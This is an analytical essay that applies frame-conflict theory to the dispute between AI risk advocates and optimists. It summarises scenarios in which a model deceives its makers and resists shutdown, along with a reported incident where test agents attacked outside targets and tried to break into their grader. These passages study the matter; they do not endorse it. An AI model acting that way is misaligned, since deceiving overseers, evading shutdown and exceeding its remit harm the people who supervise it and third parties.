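# Frame conflict between AI risk advocates and AI optimists

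## What is a frame, and when is a policy dispute intractable?

AI risk advocates and AI optimists have argued for years about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) will become, with little success in persuading each other. Risk advocates hold that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and that preventing this should govern policy. Optimists expect AI to go well without drastic restraint. Some optimists are accelerationists, who think faster development is good and delay is the main danger. Others see AI as a normal technology. They think it is powerful in the way electricity is, but that its effects will come gradually and people can steer it.

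In some policy disputes, the parties hold different frames, which are roughly their ideas of what the problem is, which facts bear on it and who must prove what. This is called a frame conflict, and new facts do little to end it. Donald Schön and Martin Rein of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the idea with subjects like housing, welfare and abortion in mind. Whether it also helps explain the AI dispute is a separate question.

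### From a mess to a problem

Policymakers have to decide what is wrong before anyone can fix it. An official who visits a poor district, for example, finds a jumble of conditions, numbers, complaints and half-finished plans. Schön called deciding what is wrong "problem setting", and wrote that the difficulties of social policy "have more to do with problem setting than with problem solving". *Generative metaphor and policy-making*, an entry in the Union of International Associations' encyclopedia of world problems, opens with that line.

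People use frames to take that step. In their book *Frame Reflection* (1994), Schön and Rein define frames as "underlying structures of belief, perception, and appreciation". Belief covers what someone takes to be true, perception what they notice, and appreciation what they count as good or bad. In *Frame-reflective policy discourse*, Rein and Schön (1991) say that the familiar split between questions of fact and questions of value does not explain how stubborn disputes proceed. The parties build the problem out of facts, values, theories and interests together, and these are hard to separate afterwards. That makes it difficult to follow the usual advice to establish the facts first and then consult your values.

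Roughly, someone builds a frame by picking out a few features of a confusing situation, naming them, and joining them into an account of what is going on. That account already contains a fault that needs fixing, so a recommendation follows easily. Schön described this move from what is to what ought to be as a "normative leap" in a 1987 talk at Strathclyde University. Laetus in Praesens' *Using Disagreements for Superordinate Frame Configuration* (1993) summarizes the talk. He also observed that policymakers may accept that the facts differ and still leap to similar recommendations, so long as they stay inside the frame they have chosen.

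Metaphors often lead people from describing a problem to proposing a solution. In *Generative metaphor*, first published in 1979, Schön (1993) describes how people take a way of seeing from one area of life and apply it to another, mostly without noticing. For example, calling something a disease implies that it needs a cure. Schön took the feeling that both the problem and the solution are obvious as a sign that such a metaphor is at work.

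In media research, "framing" often means that a journalist or campaigner deliberately stresses some aspects of a story to win an audience over. Braun (2015) points out in *Between representation and narration*, a survey of how scholars use the word, that Schön and Rein meant something less calculated. Frames in their sense are usually tacit, and the people who hold them cannot easily reason about them. Someone with such a frame may feel that they are just describing what is there, whereas a campaigner who spins a story knows there is another way to tell it.

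### One district, two policies

Schön's own example is the slum. Take a run-down district in an American city around 1950. The houses are old and crowded, the rooms are dark, and there are few parks. The district also has shopkeepers who know their customers, low rents, and families whose relatives live around the corner. Suppose everyone agrees on all of this.

Calling the district "blighted" draws attention to the crowding, dark rooms and missing parks, and treats them as symptoms of one disease. Blight spreads and comes back, so repairing single houses looks pointless, and the sensible response seems to be to clear the whole area and build something healthy in its place. Residents still have relatives around the corner, but those ties are not part of the diagnosis.

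The United States Supreme Court reasoned in almost exactly this way in *Berman v. Parker* (1954), a case about the southwest quadrant of Washington, D.C. In the opinion, which Brion (1992) goes through in *The Meaning of the City*, the Court reported that experts had concluded the area would revert to a slum "as though possessed of a congenital disease" unless somebody planned it as a whole. Congress had created a Redevelopment Land Agency that could take title to all the land, raze everything on it, lay new streets and services, and sell most of the parcels to private developers.

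One of the owners, Morris, ran a department store there and objected that the store was neither dilapidated nor unsanitary, so the agency had no reason to demolish it to cure a slum. The lower court partly agreed. It held that the government could clear slum housing but could not seize sound property merely because planners had a better idea of what the neighborhood should look like. The Supreme Court disagreed and let the taking go ahead. The store's condition was never really in doubt, but whether it was decisive or hardly mattered depended on whether the disease was thought to lie in individual buildings or in the district as a whole.

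If the same district is called a "natural community", attention shifts to its shops and the relatives who live there. The problem is now that somebody threatens to break the community up, and Schön describes the matching remedy as protecting or restoring it. That means repairing the houses and letting people stay. Demolition, the remedy under the earlier description, becomes the harm. Even the crowding can change its meaning, since families who squeeze into small flats to stay near each other may need more money or better plumbing and have no wish to move.

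Each side can argue for its policy without saying anything false. The planner can admit that the neighbors are fond of one another, and the defender of the community can admit that the plumbing is terrible. Either admission does little to weaken the speaker's case, because the case doesn't rely on the fact being admitted.

The example is simplified, and plenty of people would see both the bad housing and the good neighbors. Schön said that a metaphor holds people under a kind of "spell" while it stays tacit, but that they can break it by stating the metaphor explicitly and asking where the comparison fails. For example, one could reasonably ask the planners in Washington whether buildings are contagious in the way diseases are, and evidence would help answer that.

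### Disagreements and controversies

Schön and Rein distinguish policy disagreements from policy controversies. In a policy disagreement, the parties share a frame and could settle the matter by examining the facts. In a policy controversy, they have different frames and disagree about which facts matter and what the facts mean, so examining the facts does little to settle the dispute.

Brion's article contains a good example of the first kind. Brion, a law professor, asks why private owners had not improved the land in southwest Washington themselves, and finds several possible answers. Perhaps the residents could not afford anything better, in which case the government should transfer money to them. Perhaps lenders refused credit to neighborhoods because of their racial or ethnic make-up, known as redlining, in which case the remedy is to ban discriminatory lending. Or each owner may have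 been waiting for the others to go first, because repairing a house raises the value of the house next door. A strictly enforced building code would solve that problem. The government would need its power to take land only if a developer needed one large site and the last few owners were holding out for a huge price.

These diagnoses lead to very different policies, and people could argue heatedly over them. But they all belong to one frame, in which the problem is too little investment in land, and records of incomes, loans and ownership would do much to decide between them. Brion complains that the Court never asked for such evidence and mostly repeated the agency's assertions. A resident might instead object that the district is a community and that the planners are about to destroy it, which loan records can't settle. The resident and the planners are in a policy controversy, while the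 economists are still having a policy disagreement.

A single dispute can include both disagreements that evidence could settle and disagreements that come from conflicting frames. If people call the whole dispute a "frame conflict" too early, they may not check the evidence on the first kind.

Rein and Schön describe intractable policy disputes as "relatively immune" to evidence and say that they tend to last and seldom reach a final resolution. An election, a power grab or a bargain may settle one for a time, or it may fade when circumstances change and return later in a new form. Their examples are nuclear arms, welfare and the status of women. Elsewhere Schön made a stronger claim. As UIA reports his view, no appeal to the facts can resolve a conflict of frames, because the parties have already selected and filtered the "relevant" facts through their metaphors. In the Strathclyde talk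 he added that someone who is attached enough to a frame can deal with any evidence.

The careful version seems better. If a frame could absorb any evidence, nobody would ever abandon one because of what they saw, and it would be very hard to show that a given dispute was *not* a frame conflict. Under the careful version, evidence can matter, but it works slowly and rarely settles a dispute.

Schön also rejected simpler explanations of stubborn disputes, such as emotion, values or politics. According to Laetus in Praesens, he called these "junk categories", labels that let analysts explain away what they do not understand without questioning their own approach. This is a little quick, since people plainly do have interests and fight for them. Braun argues more convincingly that standard theories of bargaining take the parties' interests as given, even though people need some picture of the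 situation before they can tell what their interests are. A shopkeeper who sees blight may welcome the compensation check, while one who sees a community may fight the same offer in court. This does not prove that frames come first in every case, but an interest is a rival explanation only if it would be the same under either frame.

The line between the two kinds of dispute is also less sharp than the terms suggest. *Building Bridges Across Frames?* (Scholten and van Nispen, 2008) describes a middle group of problems where people are unsure about either the values at stake or the means, but are not fighting over the whole definition of the problem. They handle these problems through ordinary negotiation and bargaining. Serious difficulty begins when people dispute the definition itself, which results in what Scholten and van Nispen call a "dialogue of the deaf".

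### What people say and what institutions do

Schön and Rein distinguish rhetorical frames, which people use when they argue, from action frames, which guide what institutions do. Speeches, articles and testimony reveal rhetorical frames, but finding action frames requires studying laws, budgets and routines. Schön and Rein therefore warn against relying on speeches alone.

Policy rhetoric and practice can differ widely. Braun describes research by Lenschow and Zito on European waste and farm policy, which found that sustainability was increasingly prominent in the European Union's rhetoric but largely absent from its practice. Lenschow and Zito attributed this to entrenched institutions such as the Common Agricultural Policy, the Union's long-standing system of farm support.

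The reverse can also happen. Once Congress had given the agency in Washington the power to take, raze and sell property, officials could keep treating the district as blighted without repeatedly arguing that it was. Anyone who wants to know which frame governs a field should therefore ask what its institutions would do if the debate stopped.

### Framing as something people keep doing

Merlijn van Hulst and Dvora Yanow (2016), in *From Policy "Frames" to "Framing"*, start from Schön and Rein's work but think that treating a frame as something a person has is too static. They focus instead on framing, the ongoing activity of making sense of a situation, selecting, naming and categorizing parts of it, and telling stories about it. In their view, people frame not only the issue but also who they are and the process they are taking part in, for instance as a negotiation or as an inquiry into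 the truth.

*Discourse, framing and narrative* (Van Hulst, Metze and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a few pages of transcript from Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq War, in which Sir Roderic Lyne questions the former prime minister Tony Blair. Lyne describes a policy of containment that had kept Saddam Hussein from threatening neighboring countries, and he mentions the attacks of 11 September 2001 only as a convenient way to divide up the period. Blair politely agrees with the division, but then describes the attacks as the moment when the whole "calculus of risk" changed. When Lyne offers what he calls a fair summary, that the sanctions had been effective but needed reinforcing, Blair answers that they were "obviously eroding".

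Within minutes, the two men have alternately framed the sanctions as a success and a failure, without either saying that he is doing so. Lyne's talk of a fair summary has also framed the hearing itself as a neutral search for the facts. Van Hulst and colleagues therefore treat frames as transient, because people make them in a particular conversation and may not carry them to the next one.

Treating framing as an activity looks more like a change of emphasis from Schön and Rein than a refutation of them. Van Hulst and colleagues call the 1994 analysis "somewhat outdated", but Braun reads Schön and Rein as having already placed framing in what people do together, and credits van Hulst and Yanow with making that clear. If framing is an activity, a single essay or interview is weak evidence that its author "has" a certain frame, because the same person may put things differently to a different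 audience. And since people frame themselves along with the issue, giving up a frame can mean giving up part of who they are, which may be why it happens so slowly.

The more fluid frames are taken to be, the harder it is to say that two camps hold different ones, or to measure whether either camp has changed its frame. For a dispute in which the same people have told much the same story to many audiences over many years, the older idea of a frame as a fairly stable structure still seems useful, though the stability comes from people repeating themselves.

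### Three signs of a frame conflict

The theory implies three signs by which an outside observer could recognize a frame conflict, and a Dutch case that Scholten and van Nispen studied shows all of them. In the early 2000s the Dutch parliament set up a committee under the politician Stef Blok to find out why the country's policy on integrating immigrants had failed. After commissioning a review of the existing research and holding hearings with experts, the committee reported that integration had been a total or partial success.

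The first sign is that the parties treat different facts as relevant. The committee looked mainly at education and work, where it found progress. Leading politicians rejected the findings because the committee had passed over culture and religion, which they considered central. More data on jobs would not have helped much. This sign is weak by itself, because people also overlook facts through ignorance or haste, and in those cases pointing out the facts is enough.

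Second, they read shared facts differently. The committee accepted immigrants' progress at school and at work as evidence of success, but it credited the people involved rather than the government's policy. Even a friendly reader could therefore count that progress for or against the policy. To a critic who cared about common values, good employment figures were little evidence of integration. The sound department store in Washington is another such fact.

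The third sign is that the parties still disagree after they understand each other. It is the most telling of the three, because a misunderstanding should end once someone explains what they meant. It is also the hardest to establish, because people are quick to say that their opponents have not understood them. A decent test is whether each side can state the other's position in a form the other would accept, and whether they still disagree afterwards. The Dutch parliament never took such a test, but its response to the committee's report comes close to one. It eventually adopted many of the committee's practical recommendations, so its members had evidently read the report and found it usable, but the main conclusion still met with wide and often fierce rejection.

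## What problem does each side think it is solving?

To look for these signs in the AI dispute, we first need an account of each position that its own holders would accept. There are three positions because the optimists include both accelerationists and holders of the normal-technology view, who are optimistic for different reasons and disagree about how powerful AI will become. Most of the evidence comes from essays, books and speeches, which show what Schön and Rein called rhetorical frames. The frames that guide institutions may differ from these, and in the United States government they partly do.

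### Risk advocates: a system its makers cannot control

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the outlook behind most of these warnings into three claims. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and that this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, will speed up progress dramatically. The second is that the loop will quickly produce superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task. The third is that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, whereas electricity and the internet took decades.

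An accelerationist could agree with all of this and welcome it. Risk advocates add that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, which they call the alignment problem.

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario. In it, a fictional American company uses its AI models to speed up its own research, first as coding assistants and later as researchers. Each generation helps to train the next, until the human staff can no longer follow the work in detail. Training rewards the models for doing well on tasks and for looking honest when somebody checks, which is not the same as being honest. Eventually the staff find evidence that their best model is working against them. A Chinese rival is only months behind, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using the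 model.

In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee carries on and the AIs later kill everyone. In the other, it slows down, brings in outside researchers and regains control, although a handful of people end up with enormous power. At each step, keeping the model running looks better than falling behind, so nobody in the story needs to be malicious or especially foolish.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue more generally, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training an AI to behave well does not settle what it will pursue outside training. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI's outputs score well, rather than writing its goals line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favored ancestors who sought out energy-rich food. That left people with a taste for sweetness,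 which they now satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that a highly capable system with slightly wrong goals would have reason to gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off, almost whatever those goals were. NPR (2025), which interviewed Soares about the book, reports a related worry among risk advocates that the methods behind systems like ChatGPT have made alignment harder to work out.

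Yudkowsky and Soares's most distinctive claim is that humanity gets no second try. Engineers usually learn from failures that somebody survives. When a plane crashes, investigators find the cause, and the next plane is safer. They argue that researchers can learn from weaker AI systems in the same way, but that none of those systems will have been able to overpower humanity. Whatever method worked on them has to work the first time on a system that can. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that all countries should stop building towards superintelligence, under a treaty they enforce together.

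This claim also makes the frame hard to change with evidence. If good behavior from today's models is weak evidence of how a much stronger model would behave, while bad behavior is a warning, then most of what researchers can observe will either increase concern or leave it unchanged. That may be the right approach when a mistake can't be undone, but it means that years of safe use would reassure Yudkowsky and Soares far less than they would reassure most people.

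Not everyone in the camp reasons this way. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects to learn a great deal from weaker systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong, and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

Risk advocates' estimates of the odds vary as well. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, as calling 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate" while adding that nobody knows how to make a sensible one. The case for caution doesn't require near certainty. No regulator would license a reactor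 with a one in ten chance of killing its neighbors, let alone everybody, so risk advocates think developers of AI systems that carry such risks should have to show that the systems are safe.

The camp has a good record on capabilities. Williams cites the evaluator METR, which tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019, and has doubled every three to four months since 2024. METR also found that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the current acceleration. These findings bear directly on the first link in the chain. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a group of superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of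 reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the next five years, by contrast, held up surprisingly well.

Even a correct prediction of how fast AI will improve doesn't show that a superintelligent system would turn against people.

### Accelerationists: the cost of waiting

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set out the best-known version of the accelerationist frame in two 2023 essays. In "Why AI Will Save the World", published in June, he described AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, and as no more likely to come alive than a toaster. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October, he wrote that any slowdown in AI would cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder".

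The language is extreme, but the argument is simple and fairly strong. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent one death in twenty, a slowdown that delays this by two years would lead to 60 million × 0.05 × 2, or 6 million, additional deaths. Nobody will ever know which deaths AI would have prevented, so a cautious official may never feel responsible for them.

Risk advocates mostly accept that delaying AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. But risk advocates can make a similar calculation. With about 8 billion people alive, a delay that cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, far more than 6 million. An accelerationist has no reason to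 accept that figure, because if AI is a tool that cannot turn on its owners, there is no such risk for the delay to reduce.

Andreessen's second argument is that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all set off panics, yet each did far more good than harm. He granted that some new technologies have led to bad outcomes, but thought the pattern should make people suspicious of the latest alarm. This is a reasonable starting point, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that AI is different. But it can't settle much by itself, because people can only look back on technologies that didn't kill everyone.

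Accelerationists also worry that regulation could concentrate power. When the heads of AI companies asked for regulation in 2023, Andreessen suspected them of wanting protection from competitors. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) quotes his warning that the rules could create a "cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors", protected from startups and from open-source rivals, whose models anyone can download. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) calls bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and ties their fate to American technological supremacy. Large firms can afford lawyers and compliance departments, so a rule that looks neutral may still favor them. In this frame, a licensing system meant to keep AI safe could give a few companies, and the officials who license them, control over the most important technology of the century.

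David Sacks, the investor who was White House AI czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's science and technology council, made the same argument in September 2026, when AI companies called for a slower pace. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for a waiver of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace product liability. He thought liability and market pressure already discipline them.

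The last argument is that if China keeps developing AI while the United States slows down, a pause gives up the American lead without making anybody safer. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Donald Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation but attributed the warnings about AI to "negative forces". He said he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins". An accelerationist can accept the argument about China and still think AI carries some danger, as long as they think a Chinese lead would be worse.

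This last argument fits a little awkwardly with the comparison of AI to a toaster. If winning at AI decides everything, AI must be immensely powerful, which is one of the claims risk advocates make. Accelerationists can reply that AI could be powerful without having a will of its own, as a nuclear weapon is. That reply is consistent, but it means their quarrel with risk advocates is much more about whether AI will act as an agent than about whether it will be powerful.

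Some investors make less dramatic claims about AI's power. In a September 2026 interview that Li Jia reported for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, the Andreessen Horowitz partner Anish Acharya said people misread the talk of recursive self-improvement. He said the labs are using AI to improve their research process, which has a real effect but falls short of true self-improvement, and that the data do not support the idea of unlimited acceleration. He also thought fears of a "permanent underclass" were overblown, because demand for radiologists and programmers had not collapsed as many predicted. Acharya is an accelerationist, but he argues from jobs and markets, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

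### The normal-technology view: a long way from lab to workplace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the title phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They reject both utopian and dystopian pictures in which AI resembles a separate species. They say they are stating a worldview rather than defending a single proposition, and they call it a frame themselves.

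The argument depends on distinguishing four stages that people often treat as one, each with its own limit on how fast it can proceed. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is making products from those methods. Adoption is a person's or organization's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through the economy.

A lab may invent a model that reads scans better than radiologists do. A company then has to turn it into a product that works with a hospital's machines and patient records and rarely fails on unusual cases missing from the benchmarks. Regulators want to see trials. The hospital has to find the money, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Thousands of other hospitals then have to do the same, while insurers and medical schools adjust. A much better model shortens the first step but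 does little to speed up the rest.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and jobs around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades for similar reasons, which would give people time to notice and correct problems.

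"AI as Normal Technology" describes a future in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025 and controlling it makes up a growing share of human work. The paper rejects the usual conception of superintelligence as incoherent, and it also rejects the prospect of a sudden takeoff. It argues that great ability at mental tasks does not automatically give a system power over the world, because people decide what to connect it to and what it may do.

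They therefore recommend that governments focus on resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever the source. For example, criminals send phishing emails to steal passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive message has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, so it makes more sense to improve email filters and account security than to try to build a model that can't be misused. Restricting AI to a few trusted developers might make things worse by concentrating power and leaving everyone exposed if one of those developers fails. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do serious harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology, since the likely problems would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

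Narayanan and Kapoor's view has held up better than recent news suggests. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. This was a major advance in what AI can do, but it did not change how long it takes a hospital to buy software. Evidence against their view would have to come from the later stages, when organizations adopt the technology.

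The weak point of the normal-technology view is that the danger may not have to pass through all four stages. In "AI 2027", the crisis happens inside the company that builds the model. That company adopts each new version at once and needs no customers, so slow adoption by hospitals would not prevent the crisis. The view therefore depends heavily on limits to invention itself, and METR's finding that AI is already speeding up AI research casts doubt on those limits.

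Williams shares many of these doubts about superintelligence, but he says the strongest skeptical arguments show at most that risk advocates are wrong about speed and scale, not about the direction in which AI is heading. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that speed is the whole issue, because a change that takes forty years gives institutions a chance that a two-year change does not. They admit they cannot be certain, and they offer their account as the median outcome without attaching probabilities. Yet because they reject a fast takeoff, they see no need to plan for what might lie beyond the world they describe, which a risk advocate would say is the part that most needs a plan.

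### The frames side by side

| | Risk advocates | Accelerationists | Normal-technology view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is | An agent that may soon surpass its makers and pursue goals they did not choose | A tool that people own and direct, and perhaps the most valuable one ever | A general-purpose technology that people and organizations can keep under control |
| What the danger is | Loss of control, ending in extinction or permanent disempowerment | Late cures and lost growth, a cartel of licensed firms, a Chinese lead | Accidents, misuse and inequality, and drastic policy based on a wrong forecast |
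| Which past cases it resembles | Human evolution, and engineering where the first failure is fatal | Electric light, cars, radio and the panics about them | Electricity and the internet, with decades between invention and effect |
| What counts as evidence | Trends in capability, AI's share in AI research, misbehavior in tests | Benefits of earlier technologies, jobs and markets, China's progress | Use at work, reliability outside the lab, how quickly organizations change |
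| Who bears the burden of proof | Developers, before they build | Anyone who wants to restrict AI | Anyone who wants drastic measures |
| What to do | Stop, or slow down until researchers know how to align AI | Build quickly and leave discipline to competition and liability | Reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient |

Few people say outright who they think must prove what, but their proposals usually show it. Sacks, for example, chooses product liability over an approval process. Under an approval process, a company has to satisfy an official before it releases a product. Under product liability, it can release the product first and then answer in court to anyone who can show that it harmed them. Many people would consider liability a sensible way to treat a new technology, but for a risk advocate it misses the point, because nobody would be left to sue if AI caused human extinction.

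The same historical comparison can also support more than one frame. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity to suggest that society will have time to adapt. Dawn Song, a computer scientist who supports tools for slowing AI development, used the same comparison to argue that if AI is going to change as much as electricity did, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it.

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how two people can agree on most of what happened and still see different problems. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a swarm of AI agents. The agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. No one was hurt and the damage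 was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, sees the problem as negligence in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He points out that millions of programmers use similar agents with few problems. By his account, OpenAI added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran the agents with poor containment. He compares this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a highway in the hope that one of them wins a race. If the labs continue this way, he expects more "cyber mayhem" but no catastrophe.

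These readings call for different remedies. If the problem is what the agents had become, better containment would help only for a short time. If the problem is how the company ran its experiment, ordinary safety rules might be enough. Further facts could help decide between the readings. For example, investigators could check whether similar agents attack outsiders even when their makers have followed every reasonable precaution. To the extent that such facts could help resolve their dispute, Amodei and Newport have a policy disagreement in Schön and Rein's sense, even though they hold very different ideas about where AI is heading.

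### Who stood where in autumn 2026

For several years, an outsider could make a fair guess at whether someone wanted to slow AI down by asking where they worked. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of the biggest companies selling the technology had not signed it. They did not want to stop building AI, but they did acknowledge the danger. Two months later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

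Amodei now says that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have explained how to use the time. He says the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. As late as January 2026, he was distancing himself from the "doomers". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) describes a 38-page essay in which he warned of "almost unimaginable power" but also criticized the exaggerated language of earlier warnings.

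In July, before their bosses acted, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman added comments in support.

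Coxon resigned in early September, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and on September 12 he published his essay, which he based mainly on the speed of recursive self-improvement since the summer and the Hugging Face incident. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes the Grok models, publicly backed him within days.

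By then it was hard to tell which side people were on from their employer. AFP's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) sorts the main figures into two opposed camps and a cautious middle. It puts Amodei among the doomers, with Hinton, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The accelerationists are Andreessen, Sacks, the startup investor Garry Tan and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon are in the middle. Scientific standing is no better a guide. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio, but has spent years calling their warnings overblown.

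AFP's map is useful, but it groups together people who want quite different things. Yudkowsky and Amodei both count as risk advocates and agree on much of the problem. But Yudkowsky wants the race to superintelligence to stop, while Amodei, who runs a company building the technology he warns about, wants AI companies to slow down enough for safety work to catch up, and promises that progress "will still seem fast".

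Support for a slower pace also doesn't reliably show which frame someone holds. Someone who wants advanced AI sooner can favor slowing down now because they expect smoother progress to be faster overall. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) sums up this reasoning as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

The US government is also less uniform than Trump's remarks suggest. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes how Trump tried to stop states from regulating AI by executive order in December 2025, after Congress had refused to pass such a ban. By March 2026 he was accepting some rules on matters that worried voters, such as child safety and electricity prices, though American dominance remained the goal. In August the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, as Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling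 Back From the AI Frontier?*. Officials who saw AI as just another product would have little reason to do this. The administration mostly talks like an accelerationist, but it seems to act on a frame in which a model could be dangerous.

Party loyalty explains only some of the pattern. In September Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, called for action to slow AI development. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but feared losing America's edge over China. But Justen points out in *A guide to the AI tribes* that the populist Republican Steve Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren took the same side on at least one AI bill.

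### Critics who start from present harms

Many critics of AI belong to neither side. They are concerned with what companies and governments already do with it, such as surveillance and biased decision-making, and with who controls it, who profits and who is harmed. A debate about whether AI will kill everyone in ten years can look to them like a distraction from the people AI is hurting now.

The frame dates from the start of the present debate. In 2023 Fortune identified "at least three extremes": Andreessen, the people warning of doomsday, and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a firm critic of the AI industry. Whittaker and Andreessen both linked AI to older fights over social media moderation but drew very different lessons from them. Andreessen concluded that everybody should build as fast as possible.

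Some of this criticism has since become a popular movement. Qureshi interviewed the writer Jasmine Sun in June 2026 about "AI populists", who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to gain power at everyone else's expense. They have mostly protested and voted against data centers, the huge computing warehouses AI companies are building across the United States. A few people have turned to violence, including one who threw a firebomb at Altman's house.

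The distance between these critics and risk advocates is easy to exaggerate. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) examines the supposed split between an "Ethics" camp that cares about present harms and an "Alignment" camp that cares about future ones. It treats the picture of two hostile camps as a caricature and describes both similarities and differences between them. A person can worry about both kinds of harm. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) likewise describes a debate among a range of voices and ideologies rather than a simple clash between two sides.

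The events of September 2026 show where the agreement ends. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive companies into a race to the bottom, and thinks the existing race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But Karpf also points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell its shares to the public, and asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei thinks the central problem is that AI is improving faster than anyone can make it safe, while Karpf thinks it is that people like Amodei have so much power over AI. A slower pace would not change that.

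## What goes wrong when the two sides argue?

Two written exchanges in the AI dispute make it fairly easy to check each reply against what the other side wrote. In 2025 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote "AI 2027", replied at length to Narayanan and Kapoor, and they answered him. In autumn 2026 Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker traded open letters. All four are practiced writers who took care over their replies, so carelessness explains only a little of what went wrong.

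### Recursive self-improvement: decisive or beside the point

The Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025, two weeks after "AI 2027". The timing was a coincidence, but readers soon treated the two as opposites. Alexander replied for the "AI 2027" team in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will diffuse slowly and that people can control AI without aligning it.

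Alexander calls recursive self-improvement the "key point of disagreement". He expects it to start within 2 to 10 years and to produce models so capable that calculations about what AI can't do will no longer matter. He is puzzled that Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as "something of a sideshow".

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answered that his response "mostly talks past us". They had said little about the loop because they don't think it would lead to superintelligence. They think many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a model cannot remove them by improving its own design.

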